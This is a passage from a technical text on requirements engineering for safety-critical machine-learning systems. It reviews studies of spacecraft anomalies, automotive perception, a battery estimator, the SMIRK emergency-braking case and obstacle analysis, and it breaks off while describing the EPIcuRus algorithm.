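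The best counts of how often requirements are the problem come from older spacecraft. Lutz and Mikulski's *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (2003) analysed 326 reports from tests of the Mars Exploration Rovers and the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight. Testers and operators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote these reports whenever software did something they didn't expect.

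They adapted IBM's Orthogonal Defect Classification method. For each report, they recorded when the anomaly appeared, what condition triggered it, what the engineers fixed and what kind of fix they made. They each classified every report separately, then resolved their differences. Lutz and Mikulski later extended the test sample to 463 reports in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004).

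| What the report led to | Rover tests, 2003 (326 reports) | Rover tests, 2004 (463 reports) | Critical flight anomalies (189 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requirement, met by changing the software | 35 | 46 | 11 |
| New requirement, met by changing a procedure | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstood requirement, explained in the documentation | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstood requirement, nothing changed | 22 | 26 | 4 |
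| All reports involving requirements | 65 | 80 | 25 |

In the larger test sample, 80 reports, about one in six, involved requirements, and in 31 of these the software was right and the tester was wrong. One tester expected a unit that was switched off to reject commands, but it carried them out when it restarted, as the specification required. In flight, one confusion arose because "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover. Lutz and Mikulski advise against dismissing such reports, because behaviour that surprises testers may later surprise operators, with worse results. They recommend improving the documentation or training even when the software doesn't change.

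In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examine the 11 flight anomalies that led to new software requirements. Seven of the requirements dealt with rare events, such as debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft, and four compensated for hardware that had failed or underperformed. None corrected an earlier requirement that was wrong. In one case, a damaged solar panel could not unfold as planned, and engineers added a software function because nobody could repair the panel.

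The table therefore shows what engineers changed, which was not always what had failed. The test and flight columns are also hard to compare, because the tests come from one project and include minor anomalies. Spacecraft engineers could usually tell whether the software had behaved correctly by reading its specification, but a developer who finds a surprising output from a trained model often has only a percentage to compare it with.

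### Following an error back to its cause

Once a team knows that a requirement was broken, it has to find the cause. Burton's causal model extends the chain in which a triggering condition turns an insufficiency into a wrong output. The extended chain begins with a limitation in the training data or the model's architecture, which leaves the insufficiency in the model. It ends when post-processing, such as a check that pedestrians move at plausible speeds, fails to catch the error and the system does something unsafe. Engineers can break this chain at several points, so the best place for a repair may not be at the original cause.

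The same symptom can also have different causes. Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector lists two insufficiencies behind missed pedestrians. The model may lack robustness, so that small changes in an image change its output, and he suggests training it on deliberately disturbed images. Or it may generalise poorly because nobody specified the inputs fully, which calls for a better-balanced training set and a comparison with other sensors. If the model detects a missed child once the image is slightly brighter, poor robustness is the more likely cause. If it misses small children in almost every image, the training data are a better place to start.

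Engineers also need a rule for how far back to trace a failure. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns models that predict the consequences of actions, assigns each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety became corrupted. If the training data rarely show a certain action, the model may predict its consequences wrongly, rate a bad plan too highly and violate a safety constraint. The rule counts all of this as one data failure. If engineers cannot identify a single first fault, they leave the cause unresolved. The rule stops a team from counting one gap several times, but its first stage is data and observations, so a team that wants to find missing requirements should add an earlier stage for them. Otherwise, it will record every missing dataset requirement as a fault in the data.

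Trying out repairs provides further evidence. Once Bennaceur and colleagues had confirmed that their detector's trouble with children persisted when weather and clothing contrast stayed the same, they tried several repairs:

| Repair | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger version of the detector | Model | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the vehicle still braked too late at short distances. |
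| Retraining on 50 failure examples | Data | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and failures with children and in fog remained. |
| Retraining on 1,000 examples of children | Data | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather. |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Surrounding system | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs. |

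A team that stopped after 50 examples might have concluded that the model was at fault rather than the data. A successful repair doesn't prove where the fault was either. In the last two rows, more data and more cautious braking each prevented most collisions, but only the extra data changed the detector.

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's late braking to its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. That explanation is doubtful, because a vehicle at 36 km/h travels only 1.6 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. The team studied one simulated braking system and grouped the failures largely by hand, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of its accuracy.

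### Faults in the safety argument

Sometimes the vehicle has done nothing wrong, but the argument that it is safe has a hole in it. Burton and Benjamin Herd extend the causal model to such cases in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). They trace the problem to uncertainty in three places:

- **The input space and the task.** Developers may not know everything that can happen on the street, or exactly what the model should do about it. This mainly leads to gaps in the specification.
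- **The data.** The recorded examples may be inaccurate or incomplete, so they train the model badly, test it badly or both.
- **The model.** Its complexity makes its behaviour on new inputs hard to predict, which leads to performance insufficiencies.

All of these can widen what Burton and Herd call the assurance gap, the unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the rate in operation. To find the weak points in a safety case, they ask whether the stated context of its claims is right, whether the evidence is sound, and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

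Burton and Herd point out that nobody can define "pedestrian" completely, which weakens any claim that the developers of a pedestrian detector have described all relevant inputs. One of their remedies is to change the requirement so that the model detects every obstacle, human or not. Inferring safety from measured properties is also a weak point, because a model can meet its targets for recall and robustness and still cause harm through an error that neither target covers. More test images would make the recall figure more precise but would not solve this problem. Burton and Herd recommend further safety analysis, based on the measured performance, to check whether the developers chose the right properties.

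### A battery estimator whose inputs fail

These questions also apply outside perception. Skoglund and colleagues studied a neural network that estimates the state of charge of an electric car's battery, the remaining charge as a percentage of capacity, from voltage, current and temperature. The most severe hazard they identify is linked to an estimate that is too low. The car may then keep charging a full battery, which can overheat it, release gas into the passenger compartment and, in extreme cases, start thermal runaway, a self-sustaining rise in temperature.

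One proposal is to put a simple monitor without AI, called a safety cage, around the network. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway. Engineers can then assign the strictest safety requirements to the monitor, which conventional methods can check. But the network will keep some of the safety requirements unless the monitor catches every dangerous kind of error.

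Skoglund and colleagues tested the network without the monitor. They took a published network that performs well at 25°C and fed it recorded readings with artificial faults. A computer stores each reading as 64 binary digits, or bits. They forced one bit of one input to stay at 0 or 1 throughout a battery discharge, and repeated this for bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, giving 372 faults. They compared the resulting estimates with those from the undamaged readings, using the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference.

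Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature readings most, but those distortions affected the estimates least, so engineers could not have ranked the inputs from the data alone. Errors were large only when the fault hit one of the leading bits, which set a number's order of magnitude.

The effect of a fault also depended on the charge. The network receives readings scaled to between 0 and 1. If the scaled voltage is 0.8, bit 11 is already 1, so forcing it to 1 changes nothing. If the scaled voltage is 0.4, the same fault turns the reading into 1.6. The voltage fault in bit 11 therefore had a large effect only below about 44% charge.

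This is a valid robustness test because ISO 26262 lists stuck signals among typical sensor failures, but it is weaker evidence about overcharging. The recordings cover only discharging, although Skoglund and colleagues expect the results to illustrate charging too. The error measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether a fault made the estimate dangerously low or merely too high. The study sets no limit on acceptable error, so none of the 372 results can count as a broken requirement. The immediate cause is the corrupted readings, which come from outside the network, and the specification needs to state what should happen to them.

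Skoglund and colleagues conclude that detecting such faults is critically important, but they don't derive new requirements from the results. The following changes are inferences that the experiments would support:

- The component shall reject any scaled reading outside the range from 0 to 1 before it reaches the network. This would catch the reading of 1.6.
- The component shall detect readings that are within range but implausible. Forcing one of the first exponent bits to 0 makes a voltage reading almost zero, which could make a full battery look empty.
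- The accuracy requirement shall limit underestimates separately from overestimates.
- The monitor shall measure voltage independently of the network, because one faulty voltage signal could otherwise mislead both.

The results don't justify particular numbers for these requirements. Skoglund and colleagues leave testing the monitor to future work, so there is no reason to rely on it yet. They also plan to try training the network on faulty readings, which might make some of the input checks less important.

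### When no available model is good enough

A requirement may be achievable even if the model has repeatedly failed to meet it. Skoglund and colleagues give three reasons why a requirement may need adjusting. Suitable data may be hard to find, the model may not generalise to new conditions, or the developers may lack evidence that the model complies. In the last case, the model may already meet the requirement, and more testing could be better than weakening it.

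Burton and Herd describe a cycle of collecting data, training, evaluating and optimising, with a safety analysis in each round. If the evidence still doesn't show that the model meets the requirement, the developers report the model's known weaknesses to the engineers of the larger system and renegotiate the requirement. Burton and Herd don't say how many rounds are enough. A team has a stronger case for renegotiating if more data no longer reduce the errors and different kinds of model stop improving at about the same level. The shuttle's developers could also show people the images in which the model missed a pedestrian. If people can't find the pedestrian either, the image probably lacks the necessary information, and the shuttle needs a better camera or a lower speed.

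Burton and Herd think a convincing safety argument may be possible if engineers understand either the task and its environment or the system's behaviour well, but is inconceivable with the methods of 2023 if they understand neither. A verdict like this applies only to the models and methods available at the time, so the team should record what it tried and repeat the tests when better models appear.

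## Adding requirements

If a system behaves dangerously without breaking any written requirement, engineers usually have to add one. Safety analysis often supplies a first wording that is too general to test. Engineers then rewrite it with specific numbers and conditions, but the result may no longer address the original hazard or may contradict an existing requirement.

### From one hazard to nine requirements

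Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a hands-off driving feature meant for divided highways with clear lane markings. A perception module classifies the road as inside or outside the operational design domain (ODD), and the car offers the feature only if the road is inside. In the hazardous scenario, the car is on a motorway-like road close to a real motorway. The module mistakenly locates the car on the motorway, so the car offers the feature and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

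ISO 26262 rates such an event by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how likely the situation is, E1 to E4), and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 is hardest to control). The combination gives an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, or no level. Abbaspour and colleagues rated the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which gives no level. Raising any one of the three ratings by one step would have given level A.

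Their second analysis, under ISO 21448, arrived at the same S2 and C2. Exposure plays no part in that rating, and because both values are above zero, engineers have to assess the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues did not calculate this risk. They assumed that it was too high so that the example could continue, and used a cause tree to show how a hidden flaw in what the model had learned could lead to the collision. They then took their requirement for several kinds of sensing as a baseline and refined it into nine requirements, shortened here:

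| Step | No. | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | Combine at least GPS, camera and radar to check that the car is inside the ODD. |
| Safety property: robustness | 2 | Lose less than 1% accuracy with GPS errors of up to 5 m, moderate camera noise, and light to moderate bad weather. |
| Safety property: reliability | 3 | Classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with at most one false classification in ten hours. |
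| Safety property: fairness | 4 | Keep accuracy within 2% across urban, suburban and rural areas and on dry and wet roads. |
| Hazard analysis | 5 | Compute a confidence score for being inside the ODD at least five times a second. If it falls below 0.80, request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, alerting the driver and slowing down. |
| Known insufficiencies | 6 | Check the sensors every ten minutes. If the camera is off by more than 2 pixels or GPS by more than 10 m, recalibrate or switch to redundant sensing. |
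| Known insufficiencies | 7 | If the position drifts by more than 3 m in 30 seconds, alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less. |
| On-board measures | 8 | Combine the sensors at least ten times a second and adjust their weights if one drops out. If confidence stays below 0.75 for over 100 milliseconds, enter a degraded mode with a lower top speed and alert the driver. |
| Off-board measures | 9 | Update the map every 24 hours. Without an update, do not drive fully autonomously until a new or stored map confirms the boundaries. |

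Abbaspour and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept that is not exhaustive. It is a good exercise in reviewing added requirements because the list looks thorough but has several defects. A reviewer can check whether each requirement traces to a hazard, sets a measurable criterion, is consistent with the others and can feasibly be tested.

### Tracing each requirement to the hazard

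The hazard analysis behind requirement 5 covers a car that is inside the ODD and about to leave it. In the original scenario, the car was never inside the ODD, but the module gave high confidence that it was. Requirement 5 takes effect only when confidence is low, so it does not apply when the module outputs 0.95 on the wrong road.

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend cautious logic for offering the feature, but none of their nine requirements sets a confidence level for making the offer. Requirement 3 comes closest, but it counts wrongly rejecting a suitable road the same as wrongly accepting an unsuitable one, and only the second error leads to a false offer. A requirement that traces directly to the hazard could read: "The car shall offer hands-off driving only while the map position and the camera independently indicate the same approved road." This requirement would also need its own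 limit on false offers.

Position errors matter because the two roads are close together. Requirement 2 covers GPS errors of up to 5 m, and requirement 6 requires action only above 10 m. A 7 m error that builds up over ten minutes falls between these limits and grows too slowly for requirement 7 to apply.

Requirement 7 also creates a hazard, because a car that slows to 10 km/h on a motorway could easily be hit from behind. A new requirement changes what the vehicle does, so the team needs to repeat the safety analysis with that requirement in place.

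### Measurable criteria and feasible tests

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Requirements features* defines a requirement as verifiable if someone can construct a test or analysis procedure to show that the system complies. Including a number in a requirement helps make it verifiable but doesn't guarantee it.

Requirement 3 sets two very different limits on errors. At five outputs a second, the module produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the second half of the requirement allows one. If every output counts as a classification, the module must be 99.9994% accurate, and the 99% limit has no effect.

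"One false classification" may mean one uninterrupted episode. The 1,800 wrong outputs could then form a single episode lasting six minutes, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 12 km. One tester could therefore pass a module that another fails on the same data. To prevent this, the requirement has to define when an error starts and ends, how long it may last, and which of the two kinds of error it covers.

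Testing the stricter limit is feasible. If errors occur independently, 30 hours of driving without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in ten hours. The risk target for the whole vehicle is much harder to test. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of one undesired event per million kilometres. Showing this in the same way would take about 3 million km without an event, or 30,000 hours at 100 km/h. At that speed, requirement 3 allows one false classification per 1,000 km. Meeting the risk target therefore assumes that at most one in a thousand false classifications leads to an undesired event, and none of the nine requirements supports that assumption.

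Bennaceur and colleagues added requirements to their simulated braking system too. They set limits on visibility, thresholds for processing time and confidence, and graded guarantees for braking when the detector is unsure. They report test results for their changes to the data, the model and the braking logic, but none for the added requirements.

### Consistency with the existing requirements

ISO 26262 requires a specification to be both complete and consistent. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) points out that engineers can judge completeness only relative to something else, such as an earlier hazard analysis. A specification is consistent if its requirements don't contradict each other, which engineers can check from the requirements alone.

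A set of requirements without contradictions can still contain one that never applies. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, give the example of a rule for what happens after someone holds a button down for more than five seconds, and a second rule that nobody ever holds it for more than three. The rules are compatible, but the first has no effect. They call such a requirement vacuous and treat it as a likely sign of an error.

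They tested ten sets of requirements for car components at Bosch, more than 200 requirements in all, which engineers had already reviewed by hand. Their program showed that eight sets contained no vacuous requirements, and it ran out of memory on another. In the last set, it found a vacuous rule for recovering braking energy when the accelerator pedal is at 0. Another requirement put the pedal's range "between 0 and 100", and its formal version excluded the endpoints, so the pedal could never be at 0. More than 60 other requirements separated the two, which helps explain why reviewers missed the problem. Finding and fixing it took about 30 minutes.

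The same question applies to the two confidence thresholds in the hands-off example. Any score below 0.75 is also below 0.80. If requirements 5 and 8 refer to the same score, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, before the degraded mode can begin. The two don't contradict each other, because a car can alert the driver and slow down under both. Whether the degraded mode is of any use depends on what a safe state is, which the requirements leave open:

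- If the request ends hands-off driving at once, the car never enters the degraded mode, and that part of requirement 8 is vacuous.
- If the car keeps steering until the driver takes over, it can enter the degraded mode. The apparently milder response, a lower top speed, then comes at the lower confidence, after the car has already started to slow down.
- If the degraded mode is meant only for sensor failures, the team should state that requirement 5 does not apply during one.

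Requirement 9 has a clearer fault. It bars a car with an outdated map from driving fully autonomously, but a hands-off feature with a responsible driver never drives fully autonomously. So, read literally, the requirement still lets the car offer hands-off driving with a month-old map.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, automate more of this work. A language model translates written requirements into logical formulas, and a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, answers four questions about them:

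1. Can all the requirements hold at once?
2. Can the condition that triggers each requirement ever occur?
3. Is there any situation in which the system could break the requirement?
4. Do the other requirements already guarantee it?

They applied the method to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. The set was consistent, but the solver marked two requirements as redundant. One of them covers what happens when the pressure in the venous line falls below its lower limit. Another requirement is that this pressure must stay at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit, so if that requirement is met, the pressure never falls below the limit.

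The second requirement describes what should be true, but the pressure can still drop if a tube comes loose. The first requirement is needed when that happens, so deleting it would be unwise. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to take another look. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues also say in *Scalable Redundancy Detection for Real-Time Requirements* that redundancy is not in itself a defect and is sometimes unavoidable.

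Hall and Eiers also look for ambiguity by having the language model translate each requirement several times and using the solver to check whether the translations mean the same thing. The translations differed in meaning for 12 of the 64 requirements. In one example, some translations included the endpoints of a temperature range and others didn't, the same kind of ambiguity as in the Bosch pedal requirement. After the model reworded the 12 requirements, the translations of each one had the same meaning. That meaning may still be wrong, so an engineer has to confirm it.

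These checks take a lot of time and memory for large sets, but the number of requirements is a poor guide to how much. The Bosch set that exhausted the memory had only 10 requirements, while the program checked one with 81 in seconds. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020) reduces the time and memory needed by starting with small batches. When a team adds a single requirement, a sensible first batch is the existing requirements that mention the same signals.

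A new safety requirement can also conflict with what the product is supposed to do. *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models* (2026) recommends looking for conflicts between functional and safety requirements. Some of these conflicts show up only in tests. When Bennaceur and colleagues changed their detector's architecture and thresholds, it missed fewer children, but the car braked more often when it didn't need to, which worked against their goal of smooth driving.

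### How SMIRK's requirements developed

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its requirements, test results and complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, so readers can trace its requirements from the first hazard to the last test. They limited the operational design domain (ODD) to a rural road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

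SMIRK started with one system requirement, that it shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Participants in a workshop then identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, called ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

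Each hazard led to a requirement for the learned component. The component must identify pedestrians whenever the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. To meet the second requirement, Borg and colleagues added an anomaly detector, a second network that compresses the image of a detected object and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests the object is unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK doesn't brake for it.

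The team then held a formal inspection of the requirements document. Reviewers from the partner organisations each read it alone from an assigned point of view and met two weeks later to compare findings. Reviewers who had raised a problem later checked its correction. The inspection led to two new robustness requirements: the component shall identify pedestrians irrespective of their size and irrespective of their appearance.

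The new requirements were worth adding because a general requirement can hide poor results for one group, as the shuttle's pooled recall could for children. They were logically redundant, though, since an existing requirement already covered the component's performance in every situation within the ODD, and the ODD included children.

Neither new requirement contains a number. Borg and colleagues made the size requirement measurable by applying SMIRK's general performance limits to children as a separate group. SMIRK detected 99.4% of the children within 80 m, and the requirement was 93%. The training data contained no children, which makes the result more impressive, but every child in the test was the same simulated boy.

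### What testing changed in SMIRK

The anomaly detector could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images, and they switched the detector off for objects less than 10 m away. SMIRK checks most objects before they get that close, so the change mainly affects objects that first appear near the car. The published requirement to reject unfamiliar input still has no minimum distance, so it covers distances at which the detector is off.

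They also changed the detector's input. At first it received the whole camera image, which worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone or a cube changed too little of the picture to stand out. They tried three ways of cropping the image around the detected object and kept the one that stretches the crop to a standard shape.

A separate team then tested the result on images that the developers had not used. The results within 80 m show what the anomaly detector achieved and what it cost:

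| Measure | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Pedestrians missed | 210 | 2,972 | None as a count |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test |

SMIRK met its limit on false detections only with the anomaly detector, which removed 307 false detections but also caused SMIRK to miss 2,762 more pedestrians, all within 50 m of the car. The share of pedestrians missed stayed well under the permitted 7%, and Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

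The test images contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, who accounts for 2,546 of SMIRK's 2,762 additional misses in the published counts. Nobody dressed like him appears in the training data, so the anomaly detector did roughly what its designers intended. However, the requirement to reject unfamiliar input works against the requirement to identify people regardless of their appearance. A solver would probably not find this conflict, because a perfect detector could satisfy both. Developers could reduce the conflict by training on more kinds of clothing, and they could add a limit on how often the anomaly detector may reject a real person. This limit is especially important because SMIRK keeps ignoring an object after rejecting it, even if later images are clearer.

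Tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. SMIRK braked in all 25 planned scenarios with pedestrians and in 25 variations of them, and it never braked for a simple shape. But a system that fails in 2% of runs would pass 50 runs in a row more than a third of the time. In two of the planned scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian even though it braked as soon as it could, because the person started only 15 or 20 m ahead. Both runs counted as passes because the requirement is only to brake, not to avoid the collision.

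The requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to have a pedestrian missed in more than one image, but the test allowed 3%. SMIRK failed in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test but broke the written requirement. Without the anomaly detector, it would have easily met both limits. Borg and colleagues don't explain why the limits differ. A team can avoid such mismatches by storing each limit in one place and using that value in both the requirements document and the test program.

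## Relaxing, restricting or reassigning a requirement

SMIRK's developers tested one requirement against a limit three times as loose as the written one and gave no reason. Teams often have reason to change a requirement because no model they can train will meet it. They can weaken it, narrow the operational design domain (ODD), move the duty to another component or a person, add a monitor with a fallback, or give up the function. Most of these changes leave part of the original duty undone, so the team has to make sure something else takes it over.

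### What counts as an obstacle

Requirements engineers drew up a systematic list of such changes long before trained models were common in vehicles. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, observe that first drafts of requirements tend to be too ideal. They arrange a system's goals in a tree, in which a parent goal splits into subgoals that together guarantee it. The splitting stops when a single program, device or person can be responsible for a goal. They call that goal a requirement if the software under development is responsible for it, and an assumption if something or someone in the software's environment is. Engineers generally cannot enforce assumptions.

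For the shuttle, the parent goal is to stop before reaching a pedestrian in the path. Its subgoals include having the camera component report the pedestrian at 25 m, keeping the shuttle's speed to at most 36 km/h, and braking at 5 m/s².

An obstacle O to a goal G meets two conditions, where Dom stands for the known facts about the domain:

O, Dom ⊨ ¬G

O, Dom ⊭ false

The first condition means that the obstacle and the facts together make the goal fail. The second means that the obstacle is compatible with the facts, so it can happen. Suppose tests show that at dusk the shuttle's camera cannot detect people in dark clothing until they are 15 m away. The obstacle is "a person in dark clothing is in the path at dusk". It makes the requirement fail, because the shuttle takes a second to get from 25 m to 15 m and the component has to report within half a second. It can happen on any winter evening.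 If the shuttle always returned to its depot before dusk, this situation would contradict the facts and would not count as an obstacle.

A list of obstacles is complete if ruling them all out guarantees the goal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with an aircraft whose software enables reverse thrust when the wheels turn. The designers assume that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. Three obstacles to this assumption are retracted wheels, blocked wheels and aquaplaning. The list is complete only if the engineers know that nothing else can keep the wheels from turning, so completeness depends on their knowledge of the domain, as it does for lists of hazards.

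### Ways to resolve an obstacle

Van Lamsweerde and Letier distinguish strategies that eliminate an obstacle, make it rarer or tolerate it. Here is how each could apply to the shuttle at dusk:

| Approach | Strategy | Change to the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Substitute the goal | Fence off the lane, so that nobody can get into the path. |
| Eliminate | Substitute the agent | Give the duty at dusk to a thermal camera, or to an attendant with a brake lever. |
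| Eliminate | Prevent the obstacle | End the service before dusk, which narrows the ODD. |
| Eliminate | Weaken the goal | At dusk, require a report only for people within 15 m. |
| Eliminate | Transform the domain | Light the route well enough for the camera to make out dark clothing at 25 m. |
| Reduce | Make the obstacle rarer | Give reflective armbands to people who live along the route. |
| Tolerate | Restore the goal | When the light fades, switch on stronger headlamps within a second, so that the camera can again see 25 m ahead. |
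| Tolerate | Mitigate weakly | At dusk, report either the pedestrian or that the view is unreliable. |
| Tolerate | Mitigate strongly | When a light sensor detects dusk, slow to 20 km/h, so that the shuttle stops in time despite the late report. |
| Tolerate | Do nothing | Accept the late report. |

Doing nothing is meant only for obstacles without serious consequences, which rules it out here. Abandoning the function amounts to substituting a goal higher up the tree, so it is not a separate strategy. For example, the town could meet its transport needs with an ordinary bus and a driver.

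To weaken a goal, engineers reword it so that the obstacle no longer violates it, then carry the new wording through the rest of the tree. This generally makes neighbouring subgoals stricter and higher goals weaker. If the shuttle's designers only weaken the camera component's requirement from 25 m to 15 m, the shuttle covers 10 m before its brakes take hold, has 5 m left for braking, and hits the person at about 25 km/h, so the parent goal fails. If they also tighten the speed requirement by lowering the top speed at dusk to 20 km/h, the shuttle stops in less than 9 m, about 6 m short of the person, and the parent goal still holds.

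The difference between weak and strong mitigation also depends on the parent goal. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's example of strong mitigation, a mine's pump system has to limit the flow of water so that miners don't drown. If too much water comes in anyway, an alarm gets the miners out before the mine floods, so the parent goal is met even though the subgoal has failed. A weak mitigation only secures a weaker version of the failed subgoal. For example, the message that the shuttle's view is unreliable protects nobody unless the shuttle also slows down.

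A monitor with a fallback usually has several levels. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built on language models, proposes three states: nominal, degraded and a minimal risk condition, which is a safe state planned in advance. When conditions leave the operational design domain (ODD), the system restricts its plan to the part that is still permitted or hands over to a person. The ODD can include rules as well as physical limits. For example, hospital policy may forbid a robot from driving through a crowded corridor at certain hours, even if the robot is able to do so.

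On the shuttle, slowing to 20 km/h would be the degraded state, and pulling over when the light sensor fails would be the minimal risk condition. The sensor then needs its own requirements, because one mounted under a street lamp at the stop could register daylight while the road ahead is dark.

Moving a duty to a person turns a requirement into an assumption, in van Lamsweerde and Letier's terms. The designers can specify when an attendant should pull the brake lever, but they cannot make the attendant do so. The attendant's reaction time also adds to the stopping distance. If the attendant needs 1.5 seconds to notice a pedestrian and pull the lever, the shuttle travels 15 m in that time, 5 m more before the brakes take hold, and another 10 m before it stops, for a total of 30 m. Even an attendant who sees well at dusk would be too late for a person 25 m away, unless the shuttle also drove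 more slowly.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their method on the computer system that dispatched London's ambulances, which failed twice in the autumn of 1992. One obstacle they derived was that a crew takes a mobilisation order meant for another ambulance. Their strategies suggested quite different remedies:

- The crew tells the radio operator about the swap, and the operator updates the system.
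- An automatic system keeps an ambulance from leaving the station without an order.
- The printed order no longer gives the incident's location, which appears only on a screen inside the assigned ambulance.

The obstacles they identified covered the problems that occurred in both failures, and many that did not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry report on those failures.

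The method generates alternatives, and engineers must choose between them. *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde) describes obstacle analysis as a form of risk analysis in which engineers identify, assess and resolve exceptional conditions. The choice depends on how likely the obstacle is, how bad its consequences are and what each remedy costs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier advise against choosing too early, because an obstacle may later turn out to threaten other goals.

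### A drone that fails in wind

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) shows, using a simulated delivery drone, how a team might choose between restricting a system and retraining it. The study adapts STPA, the search for unsafe control actions, to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The drone, modelled on a small quadcopter, has to carry packages through a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 m/s and deliver within 0.5 m of the target.

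A trained network contains no separate braking or steering logic to analyse, so the researchers divided the mission into phases and tested the network on each. They report results for obstacle avoidance. The drone starts on one side of a tree and has to reach a point on the other side. They ran this test 20 times at each of five wind speeds:

| Wind speed | Successful runs | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
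|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 of 20 | 95% | 75–100% |
| 9 m/s | 11 of 20 | 55% | 32–77% |
| 18 m/s | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19–64% |

The study doesn't give the confidence intervals, but they can be calculated from the counts with the standard exact method for proportions. Twenty runs are enough to show that the drone does worse at 9 m/s than at 4.5 m/s, but not that it does worse at 4.5 m/s than in still air, or at 18 m/s than at 9 m/s.

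Senczyszyn and colleagues consider the drone, as it stands, safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. For wider use, they would change the training. After an initial 20 million steps, they added stages of 3 million steps at each wind level. They also added a penalty for coming too close to obstacles.

The wind limit is hard to defend as a safety requirement on this evidence. It is the highest wind speed at which few runs failed, and there are no results between 4.5 and 9 m/s to show where failures become common. At 4.5 m/s, the true success rate could be as low as 75%. Even if it is 95%, a drone that must get around ten trees, each with an independent 5% chance of failure, would complete only about 60% of its flights.

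The limit also doesn't stop the drone from flying too close to trees. Even in still air, where every run succeeded, it sometimes came within 0.25 m of the tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues list this as a separate hazard but don't count it in their success rate. A cluster of three trees caused more violations and lowered the success rate to 90%, also in still air. Restricting the drone to obstacles like the single tree in its tests would exclude most forests.

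Restricting the ODD often also requires a monitor and a fallback to enforce the limit. The drone carries a laser scanner, satellite positioning and motion sensors, but the study mentions no wind sensor. An operator could check the forecast before take-off, but the drone would still need a way to detect rising wind and somewhere to land.

We have no published test of the second answer. Senczyszyn and colleagues left out the results of retraining for lack of space, so we don't know whether the retrained drone can fly safely in stronger wind or keeps the minimum separation. A team could also use the two answers in sequence, starting with a cautious wind limit and raising it only after a retrained drone has passed many more runs, with violations of the minimum separation counted as failures.

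### Learning the limits from test results

Five wind speeds give only a rough idea of where a requirement holds. Algorithms can search for the boundary more systematically and express it as a formula. One of the best-developed is EPIcuRus, which Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*. It takes a component M and a requirement φ, and looks for an assumption A about the component's inputs such that M satisfies φ whenever A holds. The component must be modelled in Simulink, a language for building control systems from connected blocks, and the requirement must be a logical formula.

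The algorithm begins with a sanity check by a model checker, a program that tries to prove a property for all possible inputs. If φ holds for every input, no assumption is necessary. If it fails for every input, the component is faulty and no assumption can help. Otherwise, EPIcuRus repeats three steps:

1. It generates test inputs, simulates the component and labels each test as a pass or a fail.
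2. It learns a formula that separates the passing inputs from the failing ones.
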